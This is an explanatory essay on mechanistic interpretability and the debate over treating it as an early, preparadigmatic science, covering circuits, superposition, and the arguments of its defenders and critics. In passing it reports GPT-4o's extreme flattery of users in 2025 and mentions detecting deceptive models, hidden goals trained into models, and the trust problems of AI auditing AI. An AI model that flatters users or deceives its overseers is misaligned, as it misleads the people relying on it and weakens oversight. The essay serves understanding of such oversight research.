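# The defense of mechanistic interpretability as an early basic science

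## What mechanistic interpretability studies, and what "preparadigmatic" means

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations a trained neural network performs, starting from the network's small parts, much as a programmer might recover the source code of a compiled program. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but they don't write its computations by hand. Training produces them by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. As a result, people can observe the network's behavior but mostly cannot read the computations behind it.

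In 2022 and 2023, critics complained that mechanistic interpretability had given engineers few useful tools. Defenders replied that it was a young science without settled methods, and that it was too early to judge it by its tools. They relied on a term from the philosophy of science, "preparadigmatic", and on a view of what basic research is for. Both are hard to assess without some idea of what these researchers study.

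### Features and circuits

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of earlier neurons by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer's outputs for a given input are called its activations. Together they form a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

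In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In an early layer they found neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each of these curve detectors responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. A curve at a given orientation is a *feature*, a property of the input that the network represents. Olah and colleagues took features to be directions in the space of activations. The simplest such direction is a single neuron, but a feature can also be a combination of neurons.

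Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves, and not something that happens to accompany them. They computed images that excite the neurons as strongly as possible, and got curves. They checked which photographs activated the neurons, tested them on artificial curves, and rotated pictures until one detector stopped responding and its neighbor started. The other three arguments came from the weights. Later neurons that use the curve detectors' output respond to shapes like circles and spirals, as one would expect, and the weights leading into the detectors implement a procedure for finding curves. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a replacement by hand, following their account of that procedure, and it behaved much like the original. They acknowledged that the neurons might also respond to something rare that they had missed.

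The procedure is an example of a *circuit*, a small set of features and the weights connecting them that carries out an identifiable computation. The curve detectors take much of their input from cruder curve detectors in earlier layers. The weights from a crude detector to a full one of the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, with one weight for each position in a patch of the image. The large positive weights trace a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. So the full detector fires when the crude one detects a matching piece of curve at each point along the curve. Crude detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the full detector.

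Another circuit in the same model is less tidy. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, although one would expect it to keep the clean car detector and build on it.

Neurons that respond to unrelated things are *polysemantic*. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images that excite it most contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not a feature that cats and cars share. Such neurons are a serious obstacle to interpreting circuits. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, and nobody can interpret those connections individually.

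The word "feature" has no agreed definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would count "cat plus car" as a feature just as much as "cat". The second, any property that humans understand, is too narrow because a network might find real structure that people have not yet noticed. They used the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this was slightly circular and thought it unwise to commit to any definition early.

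### Superposition

Olah and colleagues suggested that training mixes cars with dogs because doing so saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so the network can store both in the same neurons and still tell them apart later. When a network stores more features than it has neurons, this is called *superposition*.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, work through a case small enough to check by hand. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must store three features, each with a value of zero or more. Give each feature a direction of length one in the plane, at 120 degrees to the other two:

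- feature 1 points along (1, 0)
- feature 2 points along (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3 points along (−0.5, −0.87)

Storing an input means multiplying each direction by its feature's value and adding the results. Reading a feature back means taking the dot product of the stored point with that feature's direction (multiplying the coordinates pairwise and adding), then applying the ReLU. The dot product of any direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. That −0.5 is the *interference*, which means an active feature lowers the reading of each of the other two by half its own value.

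| Values of the three features | Stored point | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.2, 0 | (0.9, 0.17) | 0.9, −0.3, −0.6 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, recovery is perfect, because all the interference is negative and the ReLU deletes it. With two equally active, each comes back at half strength. A weak feature next to a strong one disappears. When all three are equally active, the stored point is the same as for an empty input, and no method of reading could tell the two apart. (A cleverer reader could repair the second and third rows. If at least one feature is absent, subtracting the lowest raw reading from all three and dividing by 1.5 gives the exact values. What a layer "stores" therefore depends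 partly on what one uses to read it.)

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, then about 95% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, and the reading is exact for those inputs. If each feature is active on half of inputs, that share falls to 43%.

Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn arrangements of this kind without being designed to. They trained small networks on artificial data to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. With five features of differing importance and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were nearly always present represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four,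 as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, networks never stored more features than they had dimensions. Larger runs also produced the triangle from the worked example.

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition occurs in artificial networks, but they called it "very unclear" what would carry over from toy networks to real ones. A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features at right angles in a two-neuron layer are both rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features, yet the directions still do not overlap and no information is lost.

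Olah and colleagues had hoped either to train networks without polysemantic neurons or to "unfold" existing networks into pure features. Training such networks has proved hard and, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), may stay impractical until researchers have far more computing power. The best-known tool for unfolding is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction in the dictionary is one feature. In the example above, the autoencoder would then recover the three original directions from the two-dimensional points.

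A direction found by such a procedure can support claims of very different strength, which Shi and colleagues sort into six levels. One of the weakest is that a property can be read off the activations. A stronger claim is that changing the feature changes the network's behavior through the supposed route. The strongest is that an account in terms of features predicts what the network will do in cases that weren't used to fit the account. Evidence for the weaker claims is not evidence for the stronger ones, since a network may carry information that it never uses.

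### Kuhn's stages

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, gave the word "paradigm" the sense used here. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used it for achievements such as Newton's *Opticks*, which were impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. People who learn a field from the same achievement share its methods and standards for good work, and seldom argue about fundamentals.

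Before Newton, people who studied light disagreed about what it was. One school held that light was particles coming off objects, another that it was a change in the medium between object and eye, and another that it involved something the eye gave off. Each author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, was fairly free to choose which observations to explain, and wrote as much against the other schools as about light. Kuhn counted these people as scientists and credited them with concepts and techniques that Newton drew on, but he called the net result of their work "something less than science".

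Kuhn used the study of electricity before Benjamin Franklin, which was in a similar state, to show how the lack of a paradigm affects fact-gathering. When no theory marks out some facts as important, all of them look equally relevant. Early accounts of electricity almost never mention that chaff, once drawn to a rubbed glass rod, bounces off again, because the bounce looked like ordinary mechanics. The paradigm that ended this state came from one school among several, whose experimenters thought of electricity as a fluid. They tried to bottle it, which led them to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to persuade other researchers of his theory, although the theory never fully accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies.

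*Normal science* follows the first paradigm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn compared it to solving puzzles because the researcher expects a solution to exist and knows roughly what one would look like. Researchers at first ignore or explain away *anomalies*, the puzzles that resist solution. If enough troublesome anomalies accumulate, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a *crisis*. The crisis may end in a revolution, in which a new paradigm replaces the old one and normal science resumes. Kuhn thought that no rule dictates when to give up a paradigm or which successor to choose, though the ability to solve puzzles usually decides the matter.

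A *preparadigmatic* field has not yet had its first paradigm. The term describes a lack of agreement among researchers. Optics, for example, had no generally accepted view of light from antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century. Kuhn called the road to a firm consensus "extraordinarily arduous" and was surprised that the early disagreements in a science ever largely disappear. So if interpretability is preparadigmatic, we should expect its researchers to lack a shared standard for judging results, and we have no reason to expect one soon. In 2020, Olah and colleagues likened interpretability to the preparadigmatic fields Kuhn described. The interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey later rejected the label in an essay titled *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*.

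### Basic, applied and use-inspired research

*Basic research* aims at understanding, without a particular application in mind, and *applied research* aims at a practical result. The sharp contrast between them owes much to *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the engineer Vannevar Bush's 1945 report arguing for public funding of American science. Stokes (1997), in *Pasteur's Quadrant*, argued that the contrast was a mistake. Practical problems inspired Louis Pasteur's studies, for example, but those studies were also basic research that laid the foundations of microbiology.

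Stokes therefore replaced the single line from basic to applied research with two separate questions. The first is whether the researcher seeks fundamental understanding, and the second is whether considerations of use guide the choice of problem. The physicist Niels Bohr represents pure basic research, which seeks understanding without being guided by use, while Thomas Edison represents work guided only by use. Pasteur represents work that combines both, which Stokes called *use-inspired basic research*.

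These categories sort research by its motives, not its results, so use-inspired work can go for years without producing a tool. But anyone who calls interpretability use-inspired has to show that a practical need steers the choice of questions, which can be hard to tell even for people close to the work. For example, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they took up toy models in order to understand neurons in larger networks, and then found the toy models "surprisingly interesting in their own right".

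The LessWrong essay *Pasteur's Quadrant*, named after Stokes's book, observes that the difference between basic and applied research matters most when the research is still a proposal and somebody is asking for money. By 2022 and 2023 mechanistic interpretability was in a similar position. It was drawing many newcomers to AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Their careers, and the grants and salaries that supported them, could have gone to other work on the same problem, so the question of whether interpretability was useful, or would become useful, now affected where people and money should go.

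## The case for treating interpretability as an early science

Defenders of mechanistic interpretability gave four arguments for treating it as an early science, often without distinguishing between them. The arguments support different advice for people deciding how to allocate money or research time. For example, someone can think interpretability deserves funding and still insist on comparing it with other methods.

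| Argument | Main claim | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Researchers have no agreed measure of progress, but they can check whether claims about a network are true | Do not benchmark it yet |
| Foundations | Superposition stands in the way of understanding large models | Fund it, beginning with superposition |
| Unforeseeable uses | Nobody can describe the uses of a breakthrough before it happens | Fund it without asking for a list of uses |
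| Taste | In a field without a paradigm, curiosity finds more than planning does | Do not steer it |

### Standards: truth before usefulness

When Olah and colleagues compared interpretability with Kuhn's preparadigmatic fields in 2020, they worried that researchers had no shared way to tell good work from bad. Researchers from deep learning tended to want a benchmark, a standard test for scoring interpretability methods, while those who study how humans use computers tended to want user trials. Olah and colleagues suggested borrowing from natural science instead. A researcher would study a network as a biologist studies an organism, make claims about what is inside it, and try to refute them.

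They suspected that people asked whether a method was useful partly because true statements about a whole network are so hard to come by. Circuits are small enough to avoid the difficulty. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. The price is that a claim about one circuit covers very little of what the model does, and Olah and colleagues could only hope that researchers would eventually break claims about behavior down into claims about circuits. Written out in steps, their argument is roughly this:

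1. To benchmark a method fairly, people need a measure that tracks what they want from the method.
2. Interpretability researchers don't agree on what they should be studying or what would count as understanding it, so they have no such measure.
3. They can, however, test small claims about circuits for truth.
4. So for now, people should judge the field by whether its claims are true, not by benchmark scores.

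This standard allows bold claims that may turn out false. Olah and colleagues cited Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two have lasted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues offered their own three claims about features and circuits in the same spirit. The last was that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

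Treating interpretability as an early science also lets researchers work without definitions. At a February 2023 talk, published as *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, an audience member asked what a feature was, and Olah admitted that he had no compelling answer. He thought this was often a productive position, and pointed to *Proofs and Refutations*, Lakatos's dialogue in which mathematics students improve their definitions by arguing over examples.

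In their 2024 essay *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn gave more reasons to distrust numbers in a young field. They started from Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same means, standard deviations and correlation. When plotted, one is a loose line and another a smooth curve, while in the other two a single stray point distorts the result. Anyone who saw only the statistics would think the four were alike. Researchers in a mature field know which statistics they can trust and where those go wrong. In interpretability, Olah and Jermyn wrote, people often invent a metric, say that it stands for some property of interest, and then measure it very carefully, with error bars. That care is wasted if the metric doesn't track the property. They compared such work to "cargo cult science", the physicist Richard Feynman's name for research that only looks rigorous.

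They had made the mistake themselves. While testing a change to dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders), they got summary statistics that looked very promising. They realized the statistics were misleading only when they later looked at the individual features.

A single number works well for choosing between two known hypotheses. Physicists can design an experiment to test general relativity against a particular rival because they have good reason to think one of the few theories they are considering is true. But a nineteenth-century physicist listing explanations for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear fusion, and measurements that only distinguished among the listed explanations would not have revealed it. Olah and Jermyn thought interpretability researchers were in a similar position, and so should first look at rich data to work out what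 the hypotheses are.

Olah and Jermyn distinguish a real qualitative finding from a pattern the researcher wanted to see mainly by what they call the *signal of structure*, a pattern too complex and orderly to be noise or a product of the instrument. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells qualify because a flawed lens can distort an image but cannot produce rows of little chambers. The finding would stand even if Hooke had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and reported none of them. Olah and Jermyn put the weights between curve detectors in the same class. Some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network, look highly structured but don't qualify, because most of the structure comes from the picture.

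The signal of structure is a good reason to believe that a pattern is real, but it doesn't settle what the pattern means. Olah and Jermyn accept this for the curve detector weights, where they say that people could still argue over the interpretation. They also concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work. So the test is better at keeping a field from chasing noise than from misinterpreting real patterns, and misinterpretation is the more likely error once researchers have good tools for finding patterns.

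The argument from standards works well against metrics that are supposed to measure understanding itself, but less well against comparisons on downstream tasks, because one can count how many harmful requests each of two methods catches without defining "feature". The interpretability team at Google DeepMind reached this view after an experience much like Olah and Jermyn's. According to the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and scored them by how accurately they reproduced activations and how few directions they needed to do it. Some designs scored better than others, but the researchers didn't know what a better score meant. Olah and Jermyn had responded to misleading numbers by looking at the features, while the DeepMind team responded by testing methods on concrete tasks, such as extracting a hidden goal that other researchers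 had trained into a model.

The argument is also silent about money. A claim about curve detectors can be true, well tested and not worth anyone's salary.

### Foundations: superposition as the obstacle

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, May 2023) gave funders more information for judging the research. By then Olah was at Anthropic, where his team had put most of its effort into superposition, and it wasn't obvious to outsiders how this would ever lead to an understanding of large models. The essay describes what he hoped to build afterwards, all of which he calls extremely speculative.

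Olah defended starting with single neurons, even for researchers who care about large models. He argued that looking inside a network for the answer to a particular question, such as whether the model is lying, can easily mislead them. Suppose a researcher suspects that some layer of a vision model contains a dog-head detector, and trains a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a layer's activations) to find it. The probe could succeed even if the layer contains only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very well, and the network combines them into a head detector one layer later. The researcher would then have good evidence for a feature that isn't in that layer. A correct account of the features and weights would expose the error. Olah compared such an account to the axioms of mathematics, which mathematicians seldom work from directly but can fall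 back on when they need to check something.

Superposition prevents researchers from giving such an account because it hides the features they would have to describe. It also hides how features relate to each other, since a network performs best when it overlaps unrelated features, like those for cars and dogs in InceptionV1. This obscures groupings that might help a person understand the network.

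If researchers could undo the mixing, Olah saw several ways in which a very large number of features might become manageable:

- *Feature families.* Curve detectors differ only in orientation, and the weights leading into them rotate along with them, so whoever understands one understands them all. In language models his team had seen neurons that respond to a particular word fragment in a particular language, which might form a family with two variables. Olah's comparison was with a database, which can have a huge number of entries and still be easy to understand.
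- *Larger-scale structure.* When designers split the layers of a vision model into parallel branches, related features collect in the same branch. A small experiment found similar groupings in a model without branches, using only the strength of the connections between features. These might be the equivalent of organs or brain regions.
- *Universality.* If the same features appear in model after model, work on one model carries over to the next. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in four different vision models by 2020, though they called the evidence anecdotal. Should universality prove mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to pick a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year".
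- *Automation.* Other AI systems could do the labeling and tracing. Olah thought this might turn out to be the best way to keep pace with AI, and would rather avoid it if possible. An auditor who relies on one AI system to check another has to trust the first, and the ways around that problem could make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods.

He also hoped that small mechanisms would explain large-scale facts about networks. His example was the *induction head*, a component of language models that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it then. Almost all of a model's induction heads form within a short stretch of training, and they produce a visible bump in the model's falling error curve.

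At the end of the essay is the aim that he called a "north star". For safety, people would like to establish that a model will never deliberately do a certain thing, in any situation it could meet. Testing covers only the situations that testers think of. If researchers had a complete list of the model's features, they could in principle go through it and show that none of them takes part in the forbidden behavior. Olah gave this a significant chance of not working. His argument then runs:

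1. To rule out a behavior in every situation, researchers need something like a complete list of the model's features.
2. Superposition hides the features and the structure among them.
3. Once researchers can separate the features, some combination of families, larger structure, universality and automation will let them cope with large models.
4. So they should work on superposition first, and nobody should conclude from the small size of the circuits understood so far that the approach cannot scale.

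Much depends on step 3, and the evidence for it comes mainly from vision models, especially their early layers. The grouping of related features fades in later layers, and Olah said in his February talk that his team didn't see it in language models at all. He thought superposition was probably to blame, which is plausible because he also expected the least superposition in the early layers. But he counted the grouping as support where he found it and used superposition to explain its absence elsewhere, and researchers could not check that explanation until they had separated the features of a language model. He told the same audience that he was "very worried" about superposition and more optimistic about scaling, though he acknowledged that nobody could yet work effectively on scaling.

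*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. The essay, written after some researchers had turned to more pragmatic work, argues that the field has kept finding circuits that are simpler and describe networks more faithfully.

### Uses that nobody can describe beforehand

Olah tried to say what the foundations were for. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought that defenders shouldn't have to. In August 2023 he commented on Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), a post that went through the proposed benefits of interpretability for AI safety and rejected nearly all of them. Ngo called this the wrong kind of reasoning for novel research. He asked readers to imagine someone describing the applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo defending astronomy on practical grounds.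 His argument has two premises:

1. Major advances in understanding have uses that people can hardly imagine beforehand.
2. Interpretability is the best bet for a principled understanding of how deep learning works.
3. So interpretability is worth pursuing, even if nobody can say what the understanding will be good for.

The first premise is easy to accept, but it gives little reason to favor interpretability because it applies to all basic research, including the projects that would compete for the same people. Charbel-Raphaël had already heard the comparison with astronomy from friends and had called it too general. The case for interpretability in particular therefore rests mostly on the second premise, which Ngo asserts in the comment without much support. Interpretability has rivals, such as the mathematical theories of how networks learn.

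The argument also doesn't settle how much interpretability research to fund. Ngo, one of the field's firmest defenders, rejected the reasoning behind the complaint that too many people were working on it. But he agreed that people were probably putting too much weight on interpretability, given the post's figures on what junior researchers were choosing. At ARENA, a training program in AI safety, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. Projects in a training program are partly practice, so the ARENA figure may overstate how many people went on to work in the field.

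*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* comes close to a compromise. It argues that a line of research should normally either show growing success at some task or come with a clear argument for why it will be useful later, but that some resources should still go to very speculative bets with no clear account of how they will help. On this view, unforeseeable uses justify a share of the budget but don't exempt research in general from having to show its usefulness.

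The computer scientist David Bau made a version of Ngo's argument at a workshop in December 2025, in reply to the DeepMind team. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) describes how glassmakers in Murano, near Venice, were turning fine glass into spectacles around 1600, a very useful product. Galileo made a telescope with Murano lenses, and the Venetian senators doubled his salary after he used it to show them distant ships. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where, in Bau's telling, there was nothing practical to look for.

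A reader objected that Galileo had hardly acted on a whim, since he hoped his observations would bear on the major scientific disputes of his day. Bau agreed and added a passage about the debate over whether the Earth moves. If Galileo was testing Copernicus's theory, he had a question and some idea of what would count as an answer, which makes him a poor model for research that has neither. Bau also goes further than Ngo in wanting researchers to ask what thinking is even if there is no practical reason to find out. People who share that wish don't need to assume that the research will later be useful, but they can't expect the wish to persuade a funder who cares only about safety.

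### Taste as a way of searching

Olah put the most radical of the four arguments in a footnote to *Interpretability Dreams*. He wrote that interpretability, being preparadigmatic, does well when researchers explore and follow their own tastes, including their sense of beauty. He expected this to produce more observations that might one day ground the field than working backwards from safety goals would. He thought the field needed "a better map of the territory" before it could move towards its goals.

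The footnote gives little beyond the conclusion, but one can fill in the reasoning from Kuhn's account of early electricity:

1. Before a field has a paradigm, nobody can tell which observations will turn out to be important.
2. To plan backwards from a goal such as detecting deception, researchers have to guess which observations are important.
3. Researchers who follow their curiosity will look in more places, including places that no plan would have picked.
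4. So the people doing the research should choose its questions, and funders shouldn't steer them towards particular safety goals.

While going through the neurons of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found some that puzzled them at first. These neurons respond when one side of their patch of the image is finely patterned and the other side is smooth. This contrast often occurs at the edge of an object with a blurred background, so the neurons probably help the network find boundaries. Nobody had set out to look for these neurons, and it is hard to see what safety goal would have led anyone to them. The example shows that curiosity can uncover real features, but it isn't evidence that those features will matter for safety.

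Curiosity was also what drew Olah to the subject. In an earlier interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he observed that people can train networks that translate text far better than any program they could write by hand. He thought the question of how the networks do it was "crying out to be answered". In his February 2023 talk, Olah called his belief that networks are full of beautiful structure "perhaps semi-rational".

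Step 3 holds only if researchers have different tastes. A small field whose members read the same few papers and learn from the same few mentors may search no more widely than one with a plan. Researchers who follow beauty also have no goal against which to notice a lack of progress, so they may go on for years. Google DeepMind therefore accepts curiosity as a way to start a project but not as a way to judge it. Its researchers aim to explore for about two weeks, then look for a concrete task that could confirm what they think they have learned, and move on if they can't find one. Two weeks is very short for the kind of discovery Olah had in mind, and the team calls the limit aggressive and says the ideal time will vary.

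In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one person thought that this sort of planning drives people away from important science, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to forecast the effects of their theories before inventing them. Someone replied that the same open-ended curiosity had driven much of the progress in AI, and so had helped create the dangers that safety researchers now want to reduce. Others answered that most progress comes from modest improvements that people can see are working.

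### Where the defenders disagree

The essay's advice to begin with superposition conflicts with its advice to leave researchers alone. Olah arrived at superposition by back-chaining. He started from a statement people would like to make about safety and asked what it would take to support it. The conflict is milder if superposition obstructs nearly every use of interpretability, since researchers would then run into it whatever their goal, but a laboratory that hires people to work on superposition is still steering them.

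Ngo also criticized back-chaining, but he recommended looking for lines of inquiry that provide useful feedback and working forward from there, rather than relying on taste. He would therefore have had grounds to drop a beautiful line of work that gave no feedback. He thought people in AI safety didn't work forward in this way enough, while most machine learning researchers thought too little about where they wanted to end up.

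Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, was further still from Olah. Commenting on the same post as Ngo, and speaking only for himself, Shah described interpretability as a bet on new *affordances*, meaning new things that people can do with a model and can then build alignment methods on. His examples included:

- automatically checking claims about which topics a model is considering while it answers, which would help in debate, a method in which AI systems criticize each other's answers
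- finding the considerations on which a model's output turns, so that testers can build cases that trip it up
- analyzing an early AI failure to find out whether the cause was deception, a badly specified goal or plain ignorance

He agreed with Ngo that it is very hard to predict which affordances years of work will produce, and he usually didn't plan backwards from them. But his goal wasn't a principled understanding of deep learning. He said he liked that goal, but that if it were his, he wouldn't pursue it through basic research on interpretability. This contradicts the main premise of Ngo's case.

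Shah also wanted researchers to apply interpretability to downstream tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, without expecting it to beat other methods yet. He said a task "keeps you honest", because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at it. Practice with tasks would also show which problems can wait. He had become less keen on projects that work out by hand how a network solves one more algorithmic puzzle, since they used familiar techniques and no longer extended what interpretability could do. Yet he had some sympathy for colleagues who feared that the work best suited to a task would not address fundamental problems like superposition. His position is probably the most useful of the four to a funder, because it separates requiring researchers to try their methods on real tasks from requiring those methods to beat the alternatives, which critics and defenders tend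 to treat as one demand.

Shah had a wider field in mind than mechanistic interpretability, though, and he mostly agreed with a much gloomier comment by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt thought that mechanistic interpretability would probably have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful at all. Researchers would have to be able to thoroughly explain almost any part of a model picked at random. He guessed that the full explanation could be at most about a thousand times shorter than the model, even using human concepts. For a model with a trillion parameters, that leaves at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. This rough figure gives some idea of how much Olah's feature families and automation would have to handle after researchers had solved superposition. Greenblatt thought that existing work was very far from explaining randomly picked parts this well, partly because researchers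 chose which parts to explain.

### Potts's replies to the skeptics

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, wrote a more academic defense for a meeting of researchers in August 2025. He and Olah were both used to skepticism and dismissal, and a longtime colleague had once told Olah that all interpretability research was "bullshit". His paper, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), answers six objections.

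Potts rejects the objection that large networks are too complex to understand. He argues that they are closed, deterministic systems that humans built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists continue to study. He also rejects the view that AI is engineering and needs results more than theory, pointing out that structural engineers need models of wind and epidemiologists need genetics. He concedes that in a young field it may be reasonable to wait before investing heavily in any one approach, but argues that people who prefer to wait should still hope that others don't.

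Another objection is that interpretability is only analysis and by definition cannot improve anything. Potts answers that this defines the field too narrowly, since the best techniques can also change models. He answers the related complaint that interpretability has improved nothing so far with examples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining a network's decisions to find a better image classifier. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design alternatives to the transformer, the standard architecture of language models. He adds that all major innovations come from close study of how networks behave, and he counts much of that study as interpretability, even when it is informal.

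Potts gives a similar answer to people who cite the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's claim that simple methods with more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. He says close study of how transformers represent word order led to better schemes, which helped models handle much longer texts. Scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough.

These replies differ from the early-science defense. Olah and Ngo asked people not to judge the field by its tools yet, while Potts argues that it has already produced some. If he is right, there is less reason to postpone comparing them with other methods. His examples also depend on a broad meaning of "interpretability". A skeptic could accept that informal study of attention patterns has improved models and still doubt that anyone needs to reverse-engineer circuits.

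Potts largely agrees with the skeptics on the sixth objection, safety, and has no success story to offer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users to an extreme degree in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behavior, traced the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no study of circuits gave a warning or helped with the fix. Potts wants the field to develop deeper theory and have more concrete successes at improving models, and he advises it to depend less on safety as its purpose.

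He then considered what he would do if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk. He would put the most resources into adversarial tests of its behavior and rely on those tests in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expected the behavioral tests to start failing as the stakes rose.

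## The case for demanding useful tools now

The critics who dealt most directly with the early-science defense accepted much of it. One of them was Stephen Casper, an MIT doctoral student who works on interpretability himself. In 2023 he published *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, twelve blog posts about the gap between interpretability research and what engineers can use. Casper thinks interpretability tools are mainly for finding and helping to fix faults in AI systems, especially those that ordinary tests would miss. Almost every plan for making AI safe relied on interpretability, so he asked why there weren't more tools that helped with real problems.

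### Casper's terms for exploratory research

Casper answers the early-science defense in the form "We just need to find out what the hell is going on." He agrees wholeheartedly. Engineers explore, play with toy models and try out new concepts all the time, and he wants safety researchers to go on doing so. But he sets some terms:

- Exploration shouldn't take the lion's share of the effort in mechanistic interpretability, as he thought it did. The field had produced few useful methods for diagnosing, debugging or editing networks.
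- Researchers should say when their work is exploratory, and should be clear about how it differs from engineering that bears directly on safety.
- They should always be able to explain how the work could plausibly lead to practical methods. If the explanation depends on steps that nobody is working on, perhaps somebody should be.

In May 2023 Casper gave Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, three reasons for his emphasis on engineering. Powerful AI systems might arrive soon, and people would then need working tools. The research was also lopsided, and he wanted to pull it "toward the middle", with a mix of basic science and engineering. Finally, applications help researchers judge progress, because it isn't clear whether a discovery about a network was useful until somebody applies it. He told Filan that the field was still largely preparadigmatic and that its lack of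 reliable tools was to be expected. But he recalled that people had voiced the same hopes for basic science since about 2017, and he could think of no remarkable progress in that time.

Defenders have the most trouble answering the point about progress. Olah and colleagues had proposed judging the field by whether its claims about circuits are true. Researchers can use that standard to catch mistakes, but not to judge whether accumulating true claims is bringing them closer to understanding a large model.

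Casper demands a plausible route, while Ngo holds that nobody can describe the uses of a breakthrough beforehand. These views conflict only mildly, because a plausible route may still be speculative. Olah's *Interpretability Dreams*, published a few months after Casper's posts, arguably provides such a route, but by Casper's standard it has a gap at scaling, a problem nobody could yet work on effectively.

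### Toy tasks and the search for hypotheses

Casper's main technical complaint is that researchers chose problems that were too easy. To reverse-engineer a network, they have to think of an algorithm the network might be running and then test whether it is. Casper believes the first step is the hard one, because it amounts to writing a program to match a system nobody understands. But most well-known studies looked at small networks, or small parts of larger ones, doing tasks so simple that a person could easily guess the algorithm.

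People use neural networks for tasks that nobody can program by hand. A method that begins with a researcher guessing the program has therefore not been tested on the kind of problem it is meant for. Casper also expects dangerous failures in advanced systems to come from complicated mechanisms, which experts are unlikely to guess. So success on a toy task shows that researchers can confirm a good hypothesis when they have one, but it is weak evidence that they could find one for a large model.

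He also worries about selection. A large network contains an enormous number of subnetworks. If researchers look at a thousand of them, and each has a 1% chance of looking meaningful by accident, about ten will, and a paper that shows only the best few will be very persuasive. Even a subnetwork that performs a task well may reveal little about the full network. In 2020 Ramanujan and colleagues showed that one can "train" a network just by deleting the weights that don't help with a task, so a search for a circuit may produce a compressed network rather than the original mechanism.

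Olah and Jermyn partly answer this with their signal of structure. The weights between curve detectors are too orderly to be an accident, however many other weights the researchers passed over, and Casper agrees that the work on curves leaves little room for doubt. But the signal doesn't show that the pattern is typical, and anyone vouching for a model's safety also has to know about the parts that researchers didn't choose to show.

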